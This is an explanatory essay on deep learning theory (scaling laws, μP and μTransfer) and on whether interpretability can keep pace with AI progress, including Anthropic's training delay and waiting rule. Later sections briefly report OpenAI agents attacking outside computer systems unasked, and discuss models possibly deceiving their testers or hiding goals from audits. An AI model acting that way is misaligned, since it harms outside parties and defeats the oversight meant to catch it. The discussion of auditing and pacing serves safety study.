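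| Resources | Questions that small models can answer get settled, and questions that need large training runs remain open. | Predicting what a large model will memorise does seem to need a large run. But many questions about small networks also remain open. |
| Access | Research speeds up wherever data and checkpoints become public. | Memorisation research has made good use of Pythia. Research on gender bias has largely ignored such models. |
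| Difficulty | Progress is slow even when experiments are cheap and researchers can record everything. | Researchers still disagree about why small networks generalise. Nobody can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance. |

Studying small networks helps separate the effects of resources and access from those of difficulty and incentives. A student can afford to train a small network and has a complete record of it, so when the student still can't explain it, the cause must be difficulty, incentives or both. This failure is good evidence that more chips and more open companies would not be enough to produce a general theory.

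Difficulty is much harder to separate from incentives. Both would slow progress on small networks, and difficulty also affects incentives, because a student is less likely to choose a problem that might take ten years. Scaling laws offer a partial test. A company that could calculate an exponent in advance would avoid a series of experiments, so companies have a strong reason to look for a method. Their apparent failure to find one suggests that the problem is hard, although a company that succeeded might have kept the method secret.

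Computing power and access are also hard to separate as obstacles for the largest models, because the same few companies have both the chips and the training records. A company could help separate them by publishing all the checkpoints of a model it no longer sells, along with the training data in the order it was used. Publishing the text might cause legal trouble, but an old model has little commercial value. If outsiders could then explain how that model had developed, using no more chips than they have today, access would have been the obstacle.

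## What does a science of deep learning offer that scaling does not?

A company can fit a scaling law without knowing why it holds, but the law applies only to the kind of design and data the company measured. With a theory of how training works, the company could also predict what would happen if the design or data changed. Simon and colleagues argue in an April 2026 paper that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is beginning to emerge.

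The fourteen researchers want a theory that starts from the training procedure, makes numerical predictions that experiments can check, and has clearly stated limits. Learning mechanics is meant to describe what usually happens, whereas classical learning theory gave guarantees for the worst case. If it succeeds, engineers should have far fewer settings to tune by trial and error and better tools for designing datasets.

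Their evidence falls into five groups. Most of it concerns networks much simpler than a commercial language model, or quantities too coarse to show what such a model has learned.

### Strong patterns first

Physicists often start with a system they can solve exactly, such as a swinging pendulum. Theorists of deep learning have the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by one set of weights after another:

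$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x$

A single layer could compute the same outputs as a deep linear network, so nobody would build a product with one. But because the deep linear network's layers multiply one another, it trains more like an ordinary deep network than a single layer does.

In 2014 Saxe and colleagues solved these equations for very small training steps, tidy input data and carefully chosen starting weights. They found that the network learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one after another, strongest first. In the simplest two-layer case, if a pattern has strength $s$ and the network has so far learned an amount $a$ of it, then

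$\dfrac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$

where $t$ is training time. Learning is slow at first because $a$ is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. Suppose the data contain two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts with $a$ = 0.001 for both. It has half-learned the strong pattern after 1.0 units of time and the weak one after 3.5. When it is halfway through the strong pattern, it has learned less than 1 per cent of the weak one.

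With a single layer, the equation is $da/dt = s - a$, and the network learns half of each pattern after 0.7 units of time. The staggered order therefore comes from depth. Researchers have suggested that learning stronger patterns first helps networks generalise, because real patterns in data tend to be stronger than accidental ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, though the equation above doesn't apply to them.

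### Lazy and rich networks

Theorists also study networks of infinite width, because averages over very many neurons are easier to calculate than the behaviour of each one. They found two kinds. In a lazy network the weights barely move during training, so the straight-line approximation holds throughout. In a rich network the weights move a lot and the hidden features change. Dividing the last layer's output by the square root of the width gives a lazy network, and dividing it by the width gives a rich one.

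The same thing happens in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a "student" network with 200 neurons learns to copy a "teacher" with three. They multiply the student's output by a constant. When the constant is 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the three directions the teacher uses. When it is 30, the loss still falls, but the weights hardly move. A large multiplier turns a tiny change in the weights into a big change in the output, so the student can fit the data without learning the teacher's features.

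An engineer who saw only the falling loss couldn't tell which of these had happened. The difference matters because lazy networks generally need more examples. It also matters because mathematicians found lazy networks first and proved a great deal about them, and much of that work describes a kind of learning that practical networks mostly don't do.

### Training at the edge of stability

Scaling laws belong to a third group, simple regularities that researchers found by measurement. Another regularity in this group concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward in its most curved direction. Near the bottom of a simple valley with sharpness $\lambda$, a training step changes the distance $x$ from the bottom to

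$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the rate is 0.1 and the sharpness is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the network swings to the other side of the valley but ends up half as far away. If the sharpness is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and every swing is bigger than the last. The boundary lies at $2/\eta$, which here is 20.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises to the boundary during training instead of staying well below it. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, using the whole dataset at every step, and the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there without training failing. Damian and colleagues later explained this by showing that once the network starts to swing, the swings push it towards a flatter part of the landscape. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that a smooth path with a penalty on sharpness closely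 follows the jagged path of real networks.

The learning rate sets the speed of training and also limits how sharp a valley the network can end up in. This partly answers Rahimi's 2017 complaint that nobody could explain such behaviour in gradient descent. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, or a settled account of how it affects performance on new examples. The fullest theory also covers training on the whole dataset at once, whereas companies use small batches.

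### Different networks, similar representations

Other results concern similarities between separately trained networks. For example, the internal representations of image and language models grow more alike as the models get larger.

One way to compare two such models is to give one a set of photographs and the other their captions, then check whether both place the same items close together. If the models are similar and one places the picture of a dog near the picture of a wolf, the other should place the caption about the dog near the caption about the wolf. How similar the models appear depends partly on the method of comparison.

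The evidence is firmer for image generators. Theorists have accurately predicted some of these models' behaviour by assuming only that the models are biased towards local structure and adapt to geometric shapes.

### Why the best learning rate changes with size

The remaining results concern hyperparameters and include the piece of theory that has most clearly saved money. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained plain networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192 neurons. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network performed very badly, if it trained at all.

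Sums of random numbers show how a constant tuned at a small size can be adjusted for a larger one. If each number is typically about 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, a sum of 100 numbers has a typical size of 10, and a sum of 10,000 has a typical size of 100. To bring the typical size to 5, the first sum must be multiplied by 0.5 and the second by 0.05. Both constants equal $5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is how many numbers are added, so anyone who has found the 5 on a small sum can use it on a large one.

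In a neural network, several quantities grow with width at different speeds. Take a network with one input, one output and $n$ hidden neurons, and no other complications:

$f(x) = (V_1U_1 + V_2U_2 + \dots + V_nU_n)\,x$

In the standard set-up, each input weight $U_i$ starts at a typical size of 1 and each output weight $V_i$ at $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the output starts at a reasonable size. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta U_i$ to every $V_i$ and $\theta V_i$ to every $U_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the example and the error. The new output contains the term

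$\theta\,(U_1^2 + U_2^2 + \dots + U_n^2) \approx \theta n$

If $\theta$ is 0.01, this adds about 2.6 to the multiplier of $x$ at a width of 256 and about 82 at a width of 8,192. A learning rate that is reasonable for the narrower network is therefore far too high for the wider one.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network stops the output from exploding. But in a very wide language model, a rate low enough to do this leaves the table that turns words into numbers almost untrained, because the effect of training that table doesn't grow with width.

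The remedy is to give each kind of layer its own learning rate. Yang and colleagues call their version the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. In the small example, it starts the output weights at a typical size of $1/n$, trains them at a rate of $1/n$, and trains the input weights at a rate of $n$. One step then changes the multiplier of $x$ by about 2$\theta$, or 0.02, at any width.

The rules are slightly different for Adam, the optimiser they used for their language models. If the width grows from 256 to 4,096, the learning rates of the hidden and output layers fall to a sixteenth of their original values, while the rate for the word table stays the same. The starting weights of the output layer and the scaling inside attention change too.

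An engineer could have found the drift in the best learning rate by fitting a curve, without any theory. But in the experiments, a wide transformer with the standard set-up did worse than the μP version even at its own best learning rate. The engineer would have found the best single rate from the curve, but would not have learned from it that using a single rate was the problem.

### Tuning a small model and copying the settings

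μP is what makes μTransfer possible. The method has three steps:

1. Set up the large model in μP.
2. Make a smaller version and try many combinations of settings on it.
3. Copy the best combination to the large model and train that once.

They tested μP by tuning a 13-million-parameter version of BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, and copying the best settings to the full model. They tried 256 combinations of settings on the small model, training each for a tenth as long as the full model. This search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings between the same two models without μP, training failed.

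The largest test used the GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion parameters. According to *μTransfer*, Microsoft worked with OpenAI on this test because it expected the largest models, which were too expensive to tune, to gain the most. The team reduced the model's width from 4,096 to 256, leaving about 40 million parameters, and searched for settings on this smaller model. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the full model.

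| Test | μTransfer, 6.7 billion | Retrained with the old settings, 6.7 billion | Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion | Original GPT-3, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, a few examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

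HellaSwag asks a model to choose a sensible continuation, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. The tuned model did worse on the last row, but across all their tests Yang and colleagues judged it comparable to the model twice its size.

The researchers report two flaws in the comparison. The retrained model accidentally used a different form of attention from the tuned model. The tuned model also kept failing for numerical reasons, so they trained it with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers used for the others. These differences may account for some of the improvement.

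### What one run saves

The calculation below uses the rule $C \approx 6ND$ to convert the 7 per cent into compute, assuming that every model trains on 300 billion tokens.

| Plan | Compute (FLOP) | Equivalent full runs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the 6.7-billion model once with the old settings | 1.21 × 10²² | 1.00 |
| Tune a small model, then train the 6.7-billion model once | 1.29 × 10²² | 1.07 |
| Train the 13-billion model once with the old settings | 2.34 × 10²² | 1.94 |
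| Try ten combinations on the 6.7-billion model itself | 1.21 × 10²³ | 10.00 |

μTransfer saves almost 90 per cent compared with ten full-size attempts. That comparison favours μTransfer, because hardly any company would train a large model ten times to find its settings, and would be more likely to guess them.

The 13-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison. If tuning makes a 6.7-billion-parameter model about as good, a company needs 45 per cent less compute, and the finished model is cheaper to run. The saving in money would have been smaller in this experiment because 32-bit arithmetic is slower. If the differences in attention and precision account for part of the gain, the saving from tuning is smaller still.

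The search also takes a smaller share of the training budget as models grow, because the small model can stay the same size. The same search would use about 0.15 per cent of Chinchilla's training budget, if the settings it found still worked at that scale.

### Where the method stops working

The theory covers width. Yang and colleagues found that settings often carry over to deeper models, longer training and larger batches as well, but their evidence for this was only experimental. Copying settings to a deeper model didn't work in one common version of the transformer. They also suggest that the small model should have a width of at least about 256 and train for at least 5,000 steps, among other limits.

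Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't transfer well between model sizes. The right values depend on both model size and the amount of data, but μP adjusts only for model size. Someone adapting a trained model to a small dataset may therefore gain little from μP.

It is also puzzling that the method is useful at all. The small model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, but if that width also made it perform as well, nobody would need to train the large one. The experiments show that at some intermediate widths, the best settings have converged but the performance hasn't. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain this in 2022. Simon and colleagues describe later work suggesting that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly as it widens and largely determine the best settings.

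It is hard to tell how much companies rely on μP today, because frontier companies seldom publish their settings. Simon says it has been widely used, but is an advocate for the theory.

### What theorists get from scaling

Simon and colleagues aren't asking anyone to stop building larger models, which have given them more to explain. Wider networks should also be closer to the infinitely wide ones that theorists can analyse.

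Many theorists treat every practical network as a rough approximation of an infinite one, an idea Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. Weather forecasters similarly approximate the continuous atmosphere with a grid, and a finer grid gives a better forecast but takes more computation. The hypothesis would be wrong if being finite turned out to help a network in some way that nothing else could.

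Yang and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-3-style model at widths from 256 to 32,768, using μP and the same settings each time. Wider models did at least as well as narrower ones at almost every point in training, though the team trained each width only once. With the standard set-up, wider models sometimes did worse, so the settings caused part of what looked like a problem with size.

Infinite width alone can't explain scaling laws. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so theorists have to let the amount of data grow with the network.

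If the theory succeeds, it will probably encourage scaling, because a company that can train the same model with less compute may train a larger one instead. μP is a slightly discouraging example for anyone who hopes theory will replace scaling, since its main use is to make large training runs go better.

### Where do scaling laws come from?

A scaling law would be much more useful if someone could calculate it before training anything. One family of explanations starts from the fact that some patterns in data are common and most are rare. Suppose a network learns patterns in order of how much they matter, and the pattern in position $k$ contributes an amount $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss until the network learns it. After the network has learned the first $n$ patterns, the loss that remains is

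$\displaystyle\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$

This is a power law. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a network has to learn four times as many patterns to halve the remaining loss. The assumption is plausible, because word frequencies in many languages also follow a power law.

The explanation's weak point is $\alpha$, because if a theorist chooses it to match the measured loss, the explanation predicts nothing that the fitted curve didn't already contain. A proper test would be to measure some property of the text, calculate the exponent from it, and only then train the models. Rival explanations, such as those based on the geometry of the data or on how networks pack many features into limited space, would need to pass the same test.

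Surya Ganguli thinks part of the problem has been solved. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026), he writes that a theoretical explanation of data scaling laws for language models "has emerged only recently". He cites a 2026 paper he wrote with Francesco Cagnetta and two others, which tries to derive the laws from the statistics of natural language. Simon and colleagues cite the same paper, but only as progress, and still list predicting the exponents as an open problem. Both can be right if the new theory covers the effect of adding text but not yet the effects of model size, design and optimiser.

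Ganguli's support for a theory isn't entirely independent, either. Imbue's *Learning mechanics* mentions that he supervised Daniel Kunin's doctorate, and another of his co-authors, Mason Kamb, worked on the paper with Simon and Kunin.

A correct theory could show how to change the exponent of a scaling law, whereas a fitted curve predicts how much more data a company needs if it continues as before. Ganguli believes that much more efficient scaling is possible, and cites earlier work on removing less useful examples from the training data. If the exponent comes from the way patterns occur in the text, then choosing different text might improve it, and researchers could use a theory to decide which text to choose.

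### How far from the limit?

Ganguli wants a science that covers brains as well as machines, partly because brains show that much more efficient learning is possible. He estimates that large language models train on about ten trillion words, which a person would need 240,000 years to read. People learn from about a hundred million words. Nobody could tell from a scaling law fitted to today's models that learning from so few words is possible.

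The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people also learn from seeing and acting. Ganguli acknowledges this but doubts that seeing more scenes and objects explains how people learned to do advanced physics. He thinks a better explanation may be that adults teach children in a sensible order, whereas a language model is trained on random pieces of text.

His comparison of energy is weaker. A brain runs on 20 watts and training a large model can take tens of megawatts, a gap of about six orders of magnitude. But these are rates of energy use, and training ends. A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours in 18 years, while a 20-megawatt training run that lasts 90 days uses about 43 million, roughly 14,000 times as much. That gap is closer to four orders of magnitude, and a company can copy the model as often as it likes after training.

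Physics also offers a possible explanation for why training works. Theorists once worried that a network would get stuck in a valley where the loss was still high. At the bottom of a valley, the loss rises in every direction. If each direction were independently as likely to go up as down, the chance of this would be about one in a million with 20 directions and negligible with a billion. The directions aren't really independent, and Ganguli says only that this intuition may play a key role, but it makes the success of such a simple training procedure less surprising.

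He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's definition of understanding, which is that people understand a system if they can predict something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. μP meets that standard in a small way, because it lets an engineer predict which learning rate will suit a large network without training it.

### Is one useful result enough?

Lawrence Chan, who wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory* under the name LawrenceC, reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper soon after it came out. He liked the overview and recommended it to people who study the inside of models. He was less convinced by the title, because he thought the paper made a stronger case that there would be some theory than that the theory would be broad or useful.

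His main complaint is that the research has had little practical use. Most of it explains things that experimenters had already found, with μP the notable exception. Engineers he had spoken to said that such academic theory hadn't helped them with large language models. That conflicts somewhat with Simon's account of how widely companies used μP, but both are reports of private conversations, and practices may differ between companies.

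Chan also argues that people could have found μP without the theory, either by experiment or from a toy model. The two-layer example above supports him, since it needs only school algebra and a fact about sums of squares. T5, a family of language models from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, supports him too. Its developers trained all of the models with one set of hyperparameters, and Yang and colleagues think this may have worked partly because the T5 optimiser happened to adjust for width in nearly the right way.

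On the other hand, the developers of GPT-3 had to lower the learning rate as their models grew, so they had good reason to look for something better. Deriving a rule from a toy model is easy once someone has shown which model to use. The theory also led Yang and colleagues to adjust all the settings together, whereas most engineers would have adjusted only the learning rate.

Chan's third objection, which is harder to answer, is that even a complete learning mechanics wouldn't reveal what a particular model has learned, so nobody could use it to audit that model for a hidden goal or a dangerous skill. He therefore doubts that it should be called a theory of deep learning.

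Simon and colleagues largely accept the limitation. They say their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They also say a theory describing everything would be as useless as a map the size of the world. They hope to support the researchers who look inside models. Those researchers often assume, for example, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, and a theory of training might show when that is true.

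They answer the complaint about usefulness by arguing that theories of small parts can help before anyone has a theory of the whole. Besides μP, they mention optimisers that came out of theoretical work, and methods for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. But they also list what makes an optimiser good as an open problem, so the optimisers are weaker evidence than μP.

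### Is the missing theory about data?

One reader of Chan's review instead concluded that if sophisticated theories of training have so much trouble explaining the best models, the important complexity may lie in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work that out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Until a theory can identify which tasks are similar, it can't predict much about what a model will be able to do after training.

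The random-labels experiment partly supports this view, because changing only the labels stopped the networks from generalising. Chan replied that the experiment had already established this in 2016, so it shouldn't be credited to the newer theories. He also pointed out that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so data can't be the whole answer.

Simon and colleagues say that we need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. Theorists have started with artificial data in which only a few directions matter. For example, each input might be a list of 1,000 numbers whose label depends on a single weighted sum of them. A rich network can learn to use only that sum, and mathematicians have proved that in such cases it needs fewer examples than a lazy one. This advantage depends on both the data and the training, which supports Simon and colleagues'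 view. Real text has no such simple description, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

### Chan changes his mind, partly

A few days after his review, Chan published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had spent the time talking to former collaborators and reading old papers. He wrote that much of his pessimism came from research on lazy networks, which he thought was beautiful but described poorly how real networks learn. He had remembered μP as the achievement of one exceptional person, Greg Yang.

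Chan now found that Yang had built on earlier research, some of it by Yang's colleagues. A team at Google Brain had studied how signals pass forwards and backwards through a very wide network before training. Around 2018, other groups had shown that infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer can learn features. Yang connected these ideas and extended them to deep networks. Chan decided that researchers in this tradition build on each other's results and make predictions that experiments confirm, and that the tradition deserved more credit than he had given it. He would now tell mathematically minded students to start with this work.

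His new view doesn't add any applications to the list. In the comments he still calls μP the main or only concrete one, and says its relevance to safety is probably slight. But the new view makes μP stronger evidence that more applications could follow, because other people can continue a line of research that several groups built over many years. If μP had been one person's stroke of luck, there would be little reason to expect another.

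He still doubts the larger claim. In his opinion, nobody has yet explained why very large networks generalise, why particular designs work, or which features a network will learn. He doesn't think the research he now admires addresses the puzzle raised by the random-labels experiment, because it concerns different questions and situations.

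## Can understanding catch up while models keep advancing?

Even if Jamie Simon gets the comprehensive theory he hopes for within a decade or so, companies will have trained many more models by then, and the theory may come too late for the decisions people wanted it for. Dario Amodei discusses this problem in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He doesn't think anyone can stop AI progress, but he thinks people can influence the order in which things happen. He wants people to understand how models work internally before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

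### Amodei's target and his dates

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a test that would probably reveal most kinds of fault in a leading model, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it with more training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, such systems could arrive three to nine years before the tool for checking them.

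Anthropic also had the nearer goal that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This sounds a lot like the MRI, although Anthropic didn't mention very advanced models in the 2027 goal.

The evidence Amodei gave in 2025 was encouraging but limited. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had probably found about 3 per cent at most. They had also traced some circuits by hand. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei expected there to be millions of such circuits.

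Anthropic also tested its methods on a model with a planted fault. Several teams found the fault, some of them using interpretability tools. The exercise showed that the tools can help, but it did not show that the teams needed them.

Anthropic still has time to meet its goal. Its audit of Sonnet 4.5 showed that its tools can find some important problems, but even the newer Jacobian lens can miss much of what a model does. To show that its tools reliably detect most problems, Anthropic would have to test them on a large set of known faults and publish how many they found and how often they raised false alarms.

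Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Eight months later, DeepMind's team decided to stop seeking complete explanations. This is less of a setback for him than it seems, because a partial explanation can still be useful, just as a doctor can use an MRI scan without a complete theory of the body.

### Is the gap getting wider?

In June 2026 Horvitz and West described a widening gap between AI's abilities and people's understanding of it. Such claims are hard to test because there is no index of understanding comparable to Epoch AI's index, which tracks the abilities of frontier models.

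If only complete explanations count, the gap has probably widened. Between 2022 and 2025, commercial models improved greatly, while the best circuit explanations of small models became much tidier but covered behaviours that were no more complicated.

Partial methods have kept up better. Amodei recalls that in 2021 Anthropic's researchers were identifying basic mechanisms in language models, such as copying. By 2025 they could check a commercial model before its release by examining its internal numbers. Someone who mainly wants to catch dangerous faults could reasonably say the gap has narrowed.

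In October 2026 the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata claimed, more optimistically, that neurons are far more readable than researchers had assumed. His data are preliminary, and the claim has met with criticism. If it holds up, it would reduce one of the main obstacles Amodei describes. Anthropic's researchers found that a few neurons clearly stood for one word or concept, but most responded to an incoherent mixture. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for many of them. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders, the method that later disappointed DeepMind's team, to separate the mixture, a step that would be unnecessary for neurons people can read directly.

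Even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a lie or a correct proof. They might also have to catalog the neurons again for each model, because the neurons involved in a task can differ between models.

### Do explanations also make models stronger?

Some research on how models work may make the problem worse, because an explanation that lets a company train a better model on the same budget also brings forward the next model that nobody understands. The work on vanishing gradients, μTransfer and the rounding error is among the clearest successes of explanation. It helped engineers train models but didn't show whether a model was honest.

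Better diagnosis could have a similar effect by making models easier to sell. Amodei noted that companies can't use AI for some decisions, such as assessing mortgages, because the law requires an explanation. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told competitors who didn't like this to invest more in it themselves. If Anthropic succeeds, some of the extra income will presumably pay for larger models.

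A defender of this research can reply that safety gains more from it than capability does, because a company can make a model more capable without a theory of training, for instance by buying more chips. But repeating the same tests won't show whether a model is deceiving its testers. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is unreliable. More tests of the same kind on Sonnet 4.5, for example, would probably have produced another perfect score.

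The cases suggest that whether understanding can catch up depends on what researchers study. Theories of training have so far mainly helped companies scale up their models, while research on the internals of finished models has mostly produced audits and corrections. This pattern could have exceptions, since the method that improved a model's behaviour by training it to state ethical principles could probably also train it to be more persuasive to customers.

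### Will AI do the explaining?

People may not have to do all this work themselves. Anthropic already uses AI to describe the features its researchers find, since nobody could label 30 million of them by hand. But AI also helps build new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

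AI helps explanation catch up only if it speeds up explanation more than model development. Suppose that without AI's help, a reliable scan would take five years to develop and a dangerous model would take two. If AI doubles the pace of both, the scan takes two and a half years and the model takes one. The dangerous model still comes first, by a year and a half instead of three.

Research that explains models may gain more from AI than other research does. Tracing circuits takes a lot of repetitive work, and a program can run thousands of experiments on a network without waiting for laboratory equipment or patients. But explanations are harder to test than attempts to raise a benchmark score, where success can be measured quickly. An AI system could produce many plausible accounts of a network that people would then have to check. If the system resembles the network it studies, it might also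 share its faults.

Simon and colleagues say that people will still need a theory they can read. Whether they will depends partly on what the theory is for. An engineer choosing a learning rate can use predictions that nobody understands, as long as they keep being right, but a regulator deciding whether a company may release a model needs reasons that other people can examine. If the only reason is that another model approved the release, the regulator has to decide whether to trust that model too.

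### A call to slow down

In 2025 Amodei mainly wanted interpretability to move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that companies also have to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and he thought a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

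He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies let independent evaluators work inside them, with access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

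He thought even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment (getting models to behave as people intend). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability, more careful operations and more testing among the things he wanted the time for.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models may have been too weak to teach much about deception, but they weren't too weak to teach how networks learn, and researchers who study small networks could have made good use of an extra year.

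He also called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is in tension with the argument that a company has to keep building frontier models to study them. If researchers can still learn so much from today's models, they could work on them for quite some time before needing the next one.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but doubted that research would slow down, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That might prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't give companies more time to understand their models before building new ones, and outside researchers would have to wait longer to study them.

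### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic had already done. The company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety and security weren't good enough by then. Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

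At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a six-week delay loses about 1.6 points of progress. Six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year, so the loss is roughly the same as from moving a tenth of the company's effort to explanation for a year. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the loss is about 3.2 points. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, so the actual loss is probably somewhat lower.

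Investors weren't alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened. They had begun trading only 11 days earlier, after an $81 billion share sale that *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest on record.

The rise in the share price is poor evidence that delay is good for business. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, points out that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares. The prospectus for the share sale had also mentioned the delay a month earlier, so careful investors already knew about it. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with its competitors and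 reduce its revenue.

Anthropic had new products to sell in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. Any loss of customers would come later, when the delayed model would otherwise have been ready.

Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that, in an earlier delay, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It still completed a record share sale in November. This is fairly good evidence that a leading company can survive losing part of its lead. But holding back a finished model is easier than not training one, and we can't infer from this delay what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

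Outsiders may also be unable to confirm a delay, since they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic decides for itself when its preparations are good enough. The blogger believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that only Anthropic knows the dates.

### What Anthropic did with the time

Most of the work Anthropic has described is on security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters, which make it harder to steal a model's weights, and began replacing other suppliers' software with its own.

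Some of the work concerned the model's behaviour. Anthropic was improving its pre-training data and its reinforcement learning tasks. It was also checking major changes to its training methods before adopting them, to see whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. These checks come closest to explaining the model, because engineers need some idea of how a change affects a model's reasoning to know whether they will still be able to follow that reasoning.

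Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Alignment staff may well study the inside of models, but Mathur gives no separate figure for interpretability.

Using the time this way makes sense because a company can fix a known security hole in an afternoon, and a thief who takes the weights can ignore all of the owner's other precautions. Explaining how a model reasons does not suit a six-week project. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic could stop for safety, but reveals little about whether it would stop to explain a model.

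### The 14-day rule

Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models significantly more powerful than earlier ones.

A waiting period is much milder than a pause, because researchers can presumably go on using the previous model. Suppose they work at speed $s_{\text{old}}$ with the old model's help and $s_{\text{new}}$ with the new one's. A wait of $w$ days then sets them back by

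$\text{days lost} = w\left(1 - \dfrac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right)$

The loss is the time needed to make up the missing work at the new speed. The following examples assume that research is twice as fast with the old model as without AI, roughly in line with METR's finding, and 2.2, 3 or 4 times as fast with the new model.

| Speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
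|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 3 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 4 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule slows research only a little when a new model is slightly better at research, and much more when the model is a big improvement. That is a sensible design for a speed limit. The length of the wait still matters if models ever build their own successors without people. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would limit them to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four.

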